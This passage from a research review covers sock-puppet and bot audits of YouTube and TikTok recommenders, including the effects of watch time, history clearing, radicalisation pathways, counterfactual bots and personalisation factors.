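| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |

Each row compares four trees with four others. With so few trees, a comparison can easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference does not prove that two settings are equivalent. To show equivalence, an auditor has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and check that the whole interval lies within that margin.

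Chandio and colleagues did not say how large an effect must be to matter, but one of their results suggests a threshold. Replacing the whole training set under a mainstream seed had an effect of 0.84 million views, which they treated as real. The interval for logging in extends to 0.99 million, so logging in could have a larger effect than that replacement. The interval for clicking stops at 0.64 million, so the advice on clicking is better supported. For watching 50% versus 25% of a video, the interval extends to 1.53 million, about the size of the smaller seed effect. The team never compared watching 10% directly with watching 100%, and the three undetected differences between those levels could add up.

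The intervals may also be too narrow, because the pairs are not independent. Four trees make only six pairs, and each tree appears in three of them. The team resampled the measured differences a million times, but that doesn't make up for having only four trees.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues, however, found in test runs that logged-out browsers received recommendations that differed in how closely they resembled the watch history. They gave no figures, but they used logged-in accounts for all their experiments. A browser that relies on cookies may also lose its history if it resets during a run of several days.

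Each of Chandio and colleagues' puppets watched the same percentage of every training video, so it never signalled a preference for one video by watching more of it. The results therefore don't show that YouTube ignores how long people watch. The team suggested that a video may start to influence recommendations once YouTube counts it as viewed, perhaps after 30 seconds, which is 10% of a five-minute video. If so, an auditor can shorten all viewing equally.

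*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) tested how watch time affects recommendations on YouTube's short videos. One group of puppets watched every video for 3 seconds. The other watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model judged the video's title to be to an assigned topic. The same model scored the relevance of each recommendation from 0 to 2. The size of the effect depended on the topic. Over 50 recommendations, the cumulative score for Russia's global influence was 8.10 with uniform viewing and 15.92 with selective viewing. For the South China Sea dispute, the scores were 5.06 and 5.75. On TikTok, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching was the strongest signal and that longer viewing strengthened it.

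### Can an auditor undo a history?

To find out whether auditors could safely reuse accounts, Chandio and colleagues trained two groups of logged-in puppets on the mainstream set and deleted one group's watch history before opening the seed. YouTube recommended more popular videos to the cleared accounts, averaging 12.34 million views against 8.47 million for the uncleared ones, an effect of 2.65 million. The topics of the recommended videos also changed. The team did not compare the cleared accounts with new ones, and they acknowledged that they had not shown that a cleared account works as well as a new one.

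In August 2022, Liu and colleagues tested ways to remove a topic from YouTube's homepage recommendations, using 140 puppets that each had a Google account. After a puppet had watched 40 videos on its topic, it applied one removal method 40 times. A control group only refreshed the homepage. Clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, reducing the topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average. Deleting watched videos from the history reduced it by 77%, and watching politically neutral news reduced it by 38%. In the control group, the share rose by 32%.

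Deletion worked less well for one topic than the average suggests. Forty deletions were enough to remove essentially everything the puppet had watched. For far-right and left-wing political videos, the topic's share of the homepage fell to zero. But for videos critical of religion, it fell only from 32% to 24%, compared with an average of 11% before any training. With five puppets and ten recommendations from each, 24% is 12 videos, so chance may explain some of this. Still, an auditor who reused these accounts could have carried one experiment's topic into the next.

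None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. Those recommendations are therefore a poor way to check whether an account is clean, because they may reflect the current video's topic regardless of any remaining history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who reused more than 150 accounts, report no trace of earlier topics in their first readings after clearing the history. This is reassuring, but a stronger test would compare the homepages of new, cleared and uncleared accounts run side by side.

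Removing a topic also doesn't determine what replaces it. *Empire Amplifier* describes a family in Kyrgyzstan who blocked popular Russian video bloggers, hoping to get more Kyrgyz videos. The parents reported that their children then watched videos almost entirely in English.

Real users have had much less success with the same buttons. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which collected data from 22,722 volunteers, reports that "Not interested" prevented only 11% of bad recommendations, while removing a video from the history prevented 29% and "Don't recommend channel" 43%. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 88% from Liu and colleagues, who tracked a whole topic's share of the homepage. Their puppets also clicked the button up to 40 times in a row and watched nothing in between, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could go on watching videos similar to the ones they had rejected.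 The puppets' result is more relevant to an auditor who wants to clean an account, but it greatly overstates what an ordinary user can expect from a few clicks.

### YouTube since these experiments

Chandio and colleagues collected their data by 2023, and YouTube has since changed how it selects videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender based on Google's Gemini language models that YouTube now uses to choose candidate videos. Its training data include the share of each past video a user watched and the time spent watching it. In one experiment, the model received the current video and a watch history of up to about 100 recent videos as separate inputs. The paper doesn't report how much weight the model gives each input, but this design makes the old advice about partial viewing riskier and strengthens the case for controlling which video is playing.

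The homepage has also changed, or at least varies by place. The puppets in *Empire Amplifier* could record six recommendations there before they had watched anything. But Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, found the homepage empty until a puppet had watched at least one video. They chose a sports video, so even their baseline reflects something the auditor did.

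Chouaki and colleagues then had logged-out puppets open news articles on other websites. For the puppets that opened misinformation, YouTube's recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale where identical texts score 1. This happened in Chrome with its default settings but not in Brave, a browser that blocks tracking. The result is preliminary, and the paper gives no margin of error. If it holds up, the choice of browser and the websites a puppet visits before YouTube are also audit settings. The team has yet to compare logged-in with logged-out puppets.

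## YouTube: following every recommendation versus behaving like a real user

Chandio and colleagues varied how their YouTube puppets logged in, clicked and watched, but each puppet still chose its next video by a fixed rule and never skipped one because it looked dull or offensive. A person shown 20 recommendations beside a video opens one or two at most, and often leaves without opening any. This difference explains much of a long dispute about whether YouTube radicalises people by recommending ever more extreme political videos.

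In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined 330,925 videos and more than 72 million comments, and found that people who commented on milder channels consistently moved on to more extreme ones. The recommender could have caused this, but those people may already have been drifting that way. In *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022), six of the seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender. Studies of what real people watched, however, suggested otherwise.

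### Following the trail

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets. They first needed a political score for each video, which they derived from Twitter. For the people who had tweeted a video, they counted how many well-known right-wing accounts (R) and left-wing accounts (L) those people followed:

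slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A count of 30 on the right and 10 on the left gives a slant of 20/40, or +0.5. The team divided the scale, which runs from −1 to +1, into five equal bands from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 random videos from one band for 30 seconds each. The team then recorded the puppet's homepage, opened a random seed video and followed the "up next" recommendation, which YouTube plays automatically, for up to 20 steps.

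The puppets' homepages reflected their training. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and a very-left video for 58.0% of the very-left ones, though about 16% of the very-left puppets received a right or very-right video first. *Consensus or conflict*, a 2026 review of research on recommenders and polarisation, describes a similar pattern in the wider evidence, in which users see a narrower range of views but are not completely cut off from others.

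After one step along the trails, the share of very-right videos that the very-right puppets received was 70% higher than the share among the seed videos, whose mix the auditors had chosen. By step 20, the difference had fallen to 37%. The very-left puppets had no comparable increase. The average slant of the very-right videos that the very-right puppets watched rose only from +0.77 to +0.79, which the team considered too small to matter.

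Earlier researchers had labelled 4,150 channels as, for example, Alt-right (a fringe far-right movement), conspiracy or QAnon. These "problematic" channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. They were recommended at least once to 36.1% of all the puppets and to 32% of those trained on centrist videos. The "problematic" label is broad, since it also covers socialist and religious-conservative channels.

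The puppets may have contributed to the rise from 1.2% to 2.5% by accepting every recommendation, since each problematic video they watched could lead YouTube to recommend more. This objection applies less to the 36.1% figure. The training videos included none from these channels, so a puppet's first encounter with one could not have resulted from watching one earlier.

The team's scoring also seems to have affected the result. An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported a rise from +0.78 to +0.83 on the right and a shift from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left, and concluded that the recommendations became increasingly radical. Both versions report the same number of puppets and videos watched, so the difference probably comes from how the team scored and grouped the videos.

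Studies disagree even about the direction of any political bias. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a bias to the right, because 44% of the puppets trained on centrist videos received a right or very-right video as their first homepage recommendation. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, built six artificial users ranging from far left to far right and concluded that the algorithm leans left.

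### What real viewers did

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) studied the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. For each political video, it identified the page the person had visited immediately before.

| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Left-wing videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 32.0% | 40.1% |
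| A website outside YouTube | 41.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Search | 6.4% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| A channel or user page | 6.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Other YouTube pages | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

The paper emphasises that only 36% of far-right views came after another video, where autoplay or the sidebar (the list beside the video) could have led to them. But the homepage also consists largely of recommendations, and including it raises the share that recommendations could have produced to about 44%, slightly more than the share from outside websites. A stronger point in YouTube's favour is that 44% is not unusual, since the same share is 41% for centrist videos and 51% for left-wing ones.

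The team also reasoned that if recommendations push people to the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a viewing session continues. They did not, and they made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones. This is good evidence against rapid escalation, but it covers a minority of sessions, because 80% consisted of a single video.

These records contain the videos people chose but not the recommendations they ignored. They also misclassify some of the routes people took to a video. Someone with several browser tabs open may appear to have come from another website when they actually followed a recommendation in a background tab, so the authors treat the share attributed to outside websites as an upper bound. Chouaki and colleagues designed their audit to test whether reading articles elsewhere changes what YouTube recommends. If it does, the distinction between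 outside websites and recommendations is less clear.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) also recorded the recommendations. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved what YouTube displayed beside each video. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist channels, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalised. They then defined a "rabbit hole" by four conditions and counted how many visits to videos still qualified as they added each condition.

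| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

A few committed people did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels. Only 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels.

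Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The conditions about subscriptions may exclude some cases, because a person who had subscribed months earlier to a channel that YouTube recommended would be counted as someone who already wanted the content. The participants also knew that the extension was recording them, which may have discouraged some viewing. Chen and colleagues also point out that susceptible people may already have become radicalised before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender and reported a 50% drop in the time people spent watching recommended "borderline" content and misinformation.

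The extension data support the finding from puppets that YouTube offers viewers more of the same. When participants watched an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations beside it were for other alternative videos. However, few participants watched alternative videos, so few saw these recommendations.

### A model of the apparent contradiction

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation with 600 users and 600 items to propose how a recommender could favour extreme videos without being the main reason people watch them.

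The simulated users are spread along a line from the political left to the right. There are 75 far-left items, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each user gives each item a utility, which is a number for how much they value it. Far-right items have high utility for users at the right end of the line and almost none for the rest, while centre items have some utility for most users.

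The recommender does not know the utilities or the topics. It has only a table of which users have consumed which items, and it uses collaborative filtering. For each user i, it finds the ten users with the most similar histories and gives each item j a score:

score(i, j) = Σ similarity(i, k) × s(k, j) / Σ similarity(i, k)

Both sums run over the ten similar users, k, and s(k, j) is 1 if user k has consumed item j and 0 otherwise. The similarity of two users is the number of items they have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their total item counts. For example, suppose a newcomer has watched one item. Anna has watched four items including that one, so her similarity to the newcomer is 1/√4, or 0.5. Ben has watched 25 including that one, so his is 1/√25, or 0.2. If these were the only two similar users, an item that only Anna had watched would score 0.5/0.7, or 0.71,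 and one that only Ben had watched would score 0.29.

In each round, the recommender offers a user 20 new items and the user picks one. The simulation first fills the table by letting every user follow their own preferences for about 60 rounds. It then takes a random user, erases that user's history, inserts a single item and starts the test. The user picks in one of two ways:

- With random choice, all 20 items are equally likely, as they are for a puppet that ignores what a video contains.
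- With utility-informed choice, an item's chance is proportional to its utility for that user.

When users started with one far-right item and chose at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so their share of the first recommendations was close to their share of the catalogue. Users who started elsewhere and chose at random also received more and more far-left and far-right items.

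This may happen because there are fewer far-right items than centre items. A fan who consumed 60 items on one topic would get through 80% of the far-right items but only 30% of the centre items, so two far-right fans have much more similar histories than two centrist fans. A newcomer who picks a few far-right items at random will closely match several far-right fans, and the recommender will then offer other items those fans consumed.

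The study judged the effect of utility-informed choice against a baseline, which was what each user would consume without a recommender if they could choose from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. In an invented example, a user gives each of the 75 far-right items a utility of 0.1 and each of the other 525 items a utility of 1. The baseline far-right share is 7.5/532.5, or 1.4%. If one of the 20 recommended items is far-right, this user picks it with a probability of 0.1/19.1, or 0.5%, which is below the baseline, so the recommender reduces the user's far-right consumption. A user choosing at random would pick the same item 5% of the time. If four of the 20 were far-right, even the utility-informed user would pick one 2.4% of the time, which is above the baseline, so the recommender would amplify the topic.

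In the simulation, consumption of extreme topics never rose above this baseline for users who followed their preferences, whichever topic they started with. The same recommender therefore steers users who choose at random towards extreme topics and leads users who follow their preferences to consume less of them.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. Using one set of parameters, they show that puppet audits and browsing studies could both be right, but not that YouTube works this way. The model's users have fixed utilities, so watching a far-right video cannot make them like far-right videos more, which is the change critics fear most. The baseline also favours the recommender, because it assumes people can choose from the whole catalogue. On YouTube, many viewers would never learn that an obscure channel existed unless someone or something suggested it.

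### Four bots with one history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran an experiment on YouTube using "counterfactual bots", which replayed real people's viewing histories and then switched to following YouTube's recommendations. The histories came from a panel of American desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. The team selected stretches of 120 consecutive videos from 125 "focal users", of whom 32 watched centrist news and 93 had far-right news diets. Far-right diets made up only 1.12% of the available histories, so the team oversampled them.

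For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. Their accounts then differed only in what they did for the next 60:

- The control bot continued with the focal user's real history.
- The "up next" bot always opened the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot opened one of the top 30 sidebar videos at random.
- The "random homepage" bot opened one of the top 15 homepage videos at random.

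The team repeated this an average of 2.6 times for each focal user, which produced 1,304 trajectories. It gave each video the partisan score of its channel, with positive numbers for the right, and calculated:

preference = y_control − y_algorithm

Here y_control is the score of what the control bot watched and y_algorithm is the score of what a rule-following bot watched. If the control bot averages 0.15 and the "up next" bot averages 0.09, the preference is 0.06. A positive result for a far-right user means YouTube's recommendations led to milder viewing than the user's own history.

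The team then fitted an equation that related this gap to the step in the trajectory and to the numbers of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60. The main coefficient, α, was positive for all three rules. The last column shows α divided by 0.08, the standard deviation of the partisan scores.

| Rule followed after video 60 | α | Interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
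| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

These differences are modest. Taken literally, the equation makes α the expected gap at the start for someone with none of the three kinds of video in their first 60, which is not quite the average gap. Each far-right video among those 60 added 0.002 or 0.003 to the gap, so 20 of them would add 0.04 to 0.06. The moderating effect was therefore much larger for committed far-right viewers, while the bots differed little for centrists. The gap did not change with the number of steps, so the bots that followed recommendations did not drift towards the extremes.

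The effect also appeared for far-left viewers, and it remained when the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to their three most visited channels. A run of far-right videos just before the switch did not make the recommendations more extreme than the user's own later choices. The authors conclude that, at least since 2019, the recommender has played "if anything, a moderating role".

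### Is the difference really a preference?

The focal user probably found some of the videos in the control bot's history through YouTube's homepage and sidebar, so that history does not show what the user would have watched without recommendations. The experiment therefore compares a person who chose videos with the help of recommendations against a bot that relies on them entirely.

Suppose a viewer would average 0.05 on YouTube without recommendations. With them, she averages 0.12, because she picks the most partisan video from each list. The recommender has raised her average by 0.07 by supplying videos she would not otherwise have found. A bot with her history that always takes the top recommendation averages 0.08. The formula therefore gives a preference of 0.12 − 0.08, or 0.04, which makes the recommender appear to moderate her viewing.

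These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't show that such viewers are common, but it can't rule them out. The experiment does show that if these people had left the choice to YouTube after video 60, they would on average have watched something milder than they did. This is strong evidence against the claim that the recommender moves a passive far-right viewer further to the right. It is weaker evidence on whether recommendations help a motivated viewer find more extreme material.

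A bot that always plays the "up next" video is a fair imitation of someone who leaves autoplay running, but few people choose at random from 30 thumbnails, as some of the bots do. Non-political videos may also account for part of the moderation. If the homepage mixes popular music and sport with political videos, a bot that picks from it at random will get a lower partisan score even if it watches no moderate political videos.

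The remaining limits concern the data. The bots replayed the histories in early 2023, up to 15 months after people had watched the videos. To fit months of viewing into two or three days, the team halved the watch times and pauses, capping them at 10 and 20 minutes respectively. It also gave every video on a channel the same score. The histories include no viewing on phones, although the earlier browsing study found that about 40% of people in a mobile panel visited YouTube each month, compared with 20% in the desktop panel.

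### How long YouTube takes to forget

Critics also say recommenders keep offering extreme content after a person has lost interest in it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which a bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. They measured the "forgetting time", which is the number of videos the bot watched after the switch before its recommendations looked like those of a centrist who had never watched far-right videos.

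Sidebar recommendations became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand. The homepage's average score also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a longer far-right history slowed the change there, and a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90 videos.

Some of the sidebar's quick adjustment may reflect the recency bias that Chandio and colleagues reported, since the switch also changed which video was playing. But if the current video were the only influence, the sidebar should have adjusted immediately.

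Watching 30 neutral videos is not enough to clean an account for an auditor who plans to measure its homepage. The bot's change of habits was unusually complete, because it never went back to a far-right video. A person trying to stop might well watch one every few days, and the study didn't test how long forgetting takes in that case.

### What a puppet that always follows can show

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that audits are of limited use for measuring how common radicalisation is unless they model how people choose what to watch. Haroon and colleagues largely accept this, since they describe their results as what would happen if users followed the recommendations. Auditors who want more realistic choices can replay real users' histories or, as Morosini and colleagues do on X, let AI agents make the choices.

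Trail audits remain useful for finding out what YouTube can recommend. Because YouTube plays the next video automatically, always following recommendations is a reasonable way to simulate someone who falls asleep or hands a phone to a child. A fixed policy also makes it easier to compare recommendations before and after YouTube changes its software, since real viewers' habits change too. And a company can act on a path that leads from ordinary news to conspiracy channels without first knowing how many people take it. In a smaller test, Haroon and colleagues trained puppets only on MSNBC or Fox News, and problematic channels made up a growing share of their recommendations as well.

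Auditors can also use puppets to measure what YouTube recommends before it has any data on a viewer. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 sessions during the 2022 French presidential campaign. In each session, a bot with a fresh browser opened YouTube's French news section, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four. Far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible in the recommendations from the first step, and the imbalance persisted in later steps. The researchers argue that studies of people with established viewing histories reveal little about this starting point.

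Their finding is compatible with the counterfactual-bot results. YouTube could favour the political extremes when it knows nothing about a viewer and still offer a committed far-right viewer milder videos than that person would choose. But some politicians' large share of recommendations could also reflect how many videos they publish. To attribute the imbalance to the ranking, an auditor would need to compare the recommendations with the videos available.

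### From recommendations to opinions

Changing what people watch does not necessarily change their opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, with 8,883 participants in four experiments. They built a website that resembled YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A randomly selected half saw balanced recommendations, with two on each side of the issue. The others saw slanted recommendations, with three on the same side as the previous video and one on the other.

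Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Random choice would have produced an estimated shift of about 12 points. Participants favoured their own side, but only by 4 to 5 points more than chance.

These people therefore behaved more like the random choosers in the amplification model than its authors might have expected. The setting probably encouraged this, because every option was a political video on the same subject and people could not always tell a video's politics from its thumbnail. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that real viewers follow strong preferences regardless of what the recommender offers.

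The slanted recommendations hardly changed participants' opinions, which were measured on a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates whose first video was conservative moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the increase had no detectable effect.

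The experiments were large enough to detect small changes, and moderates responded slightly to whether their videos were liberal or conservative. But sessions averaged only 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not adapt to each person's history. The experiments do not rule out effects from years of viewing, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. The surveys asked how willing people were to support illegal or violent action for their views on issues such as abortion and immigration. Among those who had watched at least 50 videos, 52 had become markedly more extreme and 286 had stayed about the same. The videos watched by those who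 became more extreme contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than those watched by the people who stayed the same.

The study also found that changes in what channels produced generally came before changes in what people watched. For anger, the influence ran in both directions among the group that became more extreme, which suggests that channels were also responding to their viewers. If so, past viewing partly determines which videos are available to recommend, and an audit that starts from the existing catalogue cannot measure that effect.

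These results are suggestive at best. The team compared the two groups' videos by resampling them many thousands of times, which makes the differences look highly significant even though one group contains only 52 people. That group's exposure to angry language also fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, whereas it would have risen if exposure simply escalated over time. The histories list only what people watched, not whether YouTube had recommended it.

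## TikTok: audits in which watching is already a signal

In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of TikTok that used more than a hundred bots. The reporters gave each bot an age, a location and a set of interests, and the bot expressed its interests only by stopping at certain videos and watching some of them twice. TikTok's For You page shows one video at a time and repeats it until the user swipes to the next. A bot on YouTube can record the whole list of recommendations before opening one, but a bot on TikTok has to leave the current video to see the next, and TikTok records how long it stayed.

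9to5Mac, a technology news site, transcribed the story of one bot, kentucky_96, whose interests were sadness and depression. The bot watched the 15th video, a sad one lasting 35 seconds, twice. TikTok showed another sad video 23 videos later. After about 80 videos, TikTok began to show more videos about relationships, but the bot swiped past several of these and stayed on videos about depression and anxiety. From video 224 onwards, after 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos were about sadness or depression. The *Journal* concluded that TikTok needs only one signal, how long a person lingers on a video, to identify their interests.

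TikTok replied that the bots did not behave like real users. This is a fair objection to treating 93% as typical, since kentucky_96 had only one interest, which never changed. But it does not undermine the main finding that watch time alone was enough for TikTok to fill a feed with depressing videos in little more than half an hour. According to the *Journal*, the feeds of bots with more varied interests also narrowed quickly.

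### A replication that found almost nothing

An attempt to repeat the experiment in November 2021 failed, as Aarne (2022) reports in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. The new bot connected through Atlanta and watched about 1,100 videos in one session. Only two were about depression, and the first was roughly the 700th video.

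Aarne concluded that TikTok had probably changed its recommender in response to the *Journal*. The timing is consistent with this: in December, TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) announced tests of ways to avoid showing a series of similar videos, such as ones about sadness or breakups. The Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm* notes that the company disputed the *Journal*'s method but adjusted its user controls.

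However, the two bots behaved differently. Aarne understood that kentucky_96 had watched depression videos twice and all others once, so the new bot did the same. But the *Journal*'s narration describes kentucky_96 swiping quickly past some videos, and the bot's average of under 10 seconds per video supports this. The new bot averaged about 19 seconds. Watching every video to the end removed much of the difference between how it treated depression videos and how it treated the rest.

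The new bot also had almost no chance to signal an interest by lingering, because none of the first several hundred videos TikTok showed it were suitable. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether TikTok showed depression videos to a new visitor, and hardly tested how it responded when someone lingered on them. The bot was not logged in, because TikTok required an American phone number and Aarne did not have one.

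Aarne's other bots provide broader evidence of weak personalisation. They had Finnish accounts and interests such as politics, school or disc golf, but received hardly more videos on these subjects than accounts with no particular interest. Aarne acknowledges possible reasons besides a change at TikTok. The bots used the website instead of the app and often watched for hours without a break. Perhaps only a few dozen people were actively posting about Finnish politics.

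TikTok may have identified a user's interest even if few of the videos it shows match that interest. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) cites internal TikTok documents, revealed by *Der Spiegel*, stating that the feed withheld some videos users would find interesting because this made the app more addictive.

### No neutral way to watch

In the Google audits, a control account could wait while the test account acted. A TikTok control account must keep swiping to receive any videos, so the auditor has to decide how long it stays on each one. Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a leaflet for TikTok users, lists both the time a person watched a video and whether they finished it among the things TikTok's system uses. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong signal. Every simple rule for a control account therefore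 has side effects:

- An account that watches everything to the end spends six times as long on a one-minute video as on a ten-second one. Aarne suspected that such accounts appeared to prefer long videos.
- An account that stays ten seconds on every video finishes the short one and abandons the long one.
- An account that leaves every video within a second or two appears to dislike them all.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues measured the effect of skipping. They built up an interest in cooking on one account and cloned it six times. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". An auditor who swipes quickly through a personalised feed to see what it contains may therefore reduce the share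 of the topic they are trying to measure.

Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to read a TikTok feed without reporting that anyone watched or skipped anything. The app requests upcoming videos from a server, and an auditor can repeat that request. The team did this to read the next 200 videos for one account, four clones of it and three new accounts. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original and clearly more than the new accounts. This method is passive, but it captures the feed at a single moment, so it can't show how the feed would change once a person had reacted to those 200 videos. It also required the team to intercept the app's traffic and work out its undocumented data formats.

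Auditors have chosen quite different behaviour policies:

| Audit | Matching videos | Other videos | Matching share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | Stays, and watches some twice | Swipes past at least some | 93% after video 224 |
| Aarne, most bots with an interest | Watches twice, or watches once and likes | Leaves after at most 15 seconds or half the video | Hardly above accounts without the interest |
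| Kaplan and colleagues, first phase | Watches in full | Leaves within 2 seconds | 38% to 44.5% |
| Pecher and colleagues, accounts seeded with cooking and a contested topic | Watches in full, likes and bookmarks | Leaves after 1 to 2 seconds | About 70% |

The audits also differ in their topics, dates and methods of identifying matching videos, so the table does not show how much each policy contributed to the result. The later audits still found strong personalisation, so whatever TikTok changed in 2021 did not end it.

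### From following to watching

In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) compared watch time with deliberate signals such as likes and follows. They ran pairs of bots on the TikTok website in the summer of 2021. Both bots in a pair scrolled through the same number of videos, but one also performed the action being tested, such as liking a video, following its creator or staying longer on certain videos. They ran each version about 20 times and found that following had the strongest effect, ahead of liking and longer viewing.

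This does not contradict the *Journal*. A single follow could have a large effect while watch time still determines most of what people see, because people follow accounts only occasionally but send a watch signal with every video.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues used both bots and data donated by real users. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), they ranked the signals similarly and estimated that TikTok based only 30% to 50% of its recommendations on a user's interests and behaviour. Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce both studies in the 2025 paper.

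The work took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other team's was no longer available. Boeker and Urman had given some bots an interest in a 2021 sports event, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend in 2025. Mosnar and colleagues also found that some of the older bots had watched a smaller share of each video of interest than of other videos, which could have made watching look like a weaker signal than it was.

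The new audit ran in January and February 2025. Each scenario had a control account and a test account, and both went through 250 videos on four occasions, about a day apart. Depending on the scenario, the test account connected from another country, watched some videos for longer, liked videos or followed creators. In the watch and like scenarios, it chose videos at random or by hashtags such as "cooking", "dog" and "minecraft". In some of the like scenarios, it chose videos by popular creators instead.

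Watching was now the strongest factor, followed by following. Liking videos had an effect only when they matched an interest. Watching only part of a video made little difference. Watching a video twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once, but letting it play four times had a strong effect.

Even accounts that behaved identically received very different feeds. Their hashtag similarity averaged 10%, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's 2021 audit, and Mosnar and colleagues concluded that recommendations had become more diverse. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. Boeker and Urman describe comparing the hashtags in one feed with those in the other, while Mosnar and colleagues describe comparing each video in one feed with each video in the other, and then averaging.

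Suppose two accounts receive the same ten videos, and no two videos share a hashtag. Comparing the two feeds' sets of hashtags gives an overlap of 100%. Comparing the videos pair by pair gives 10%, because each video matches only one of the ten in the other feed. Some of the apparent fall may therefore come from the calculation.

### How the metric changed the conclusion

Mosnar and colleagues measured personalisation in several ways, which gave conflicting results. One measure was popularity, because the average number of plays should fall as a feed becomes more personal and includes more niche videos. The table shows the change between the first and last 125 videos.

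| What the test account did | Control account | Test account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked videos by interest or creator | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos of interest for longer | −64% | −70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had a large effect, while watching random videos for longer seemed to make the feed less personalized than the control's. Test accounts with a defined interest hardly differed from the controls.

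The team's preferred ranking comes from a measure that counts two videos as similar if they share a hashtag or if one video's hashtag contains the other's. This correctly matches "cat" with "cutecat", but it would also match "cat" with "education". The similarity between test accounts' feeds and the controls' fell by 2.06% when the test accounts watched random videos for longer, and by 1.35% when they watched videos of interest for longer. It rose by 9.06% after random likes.

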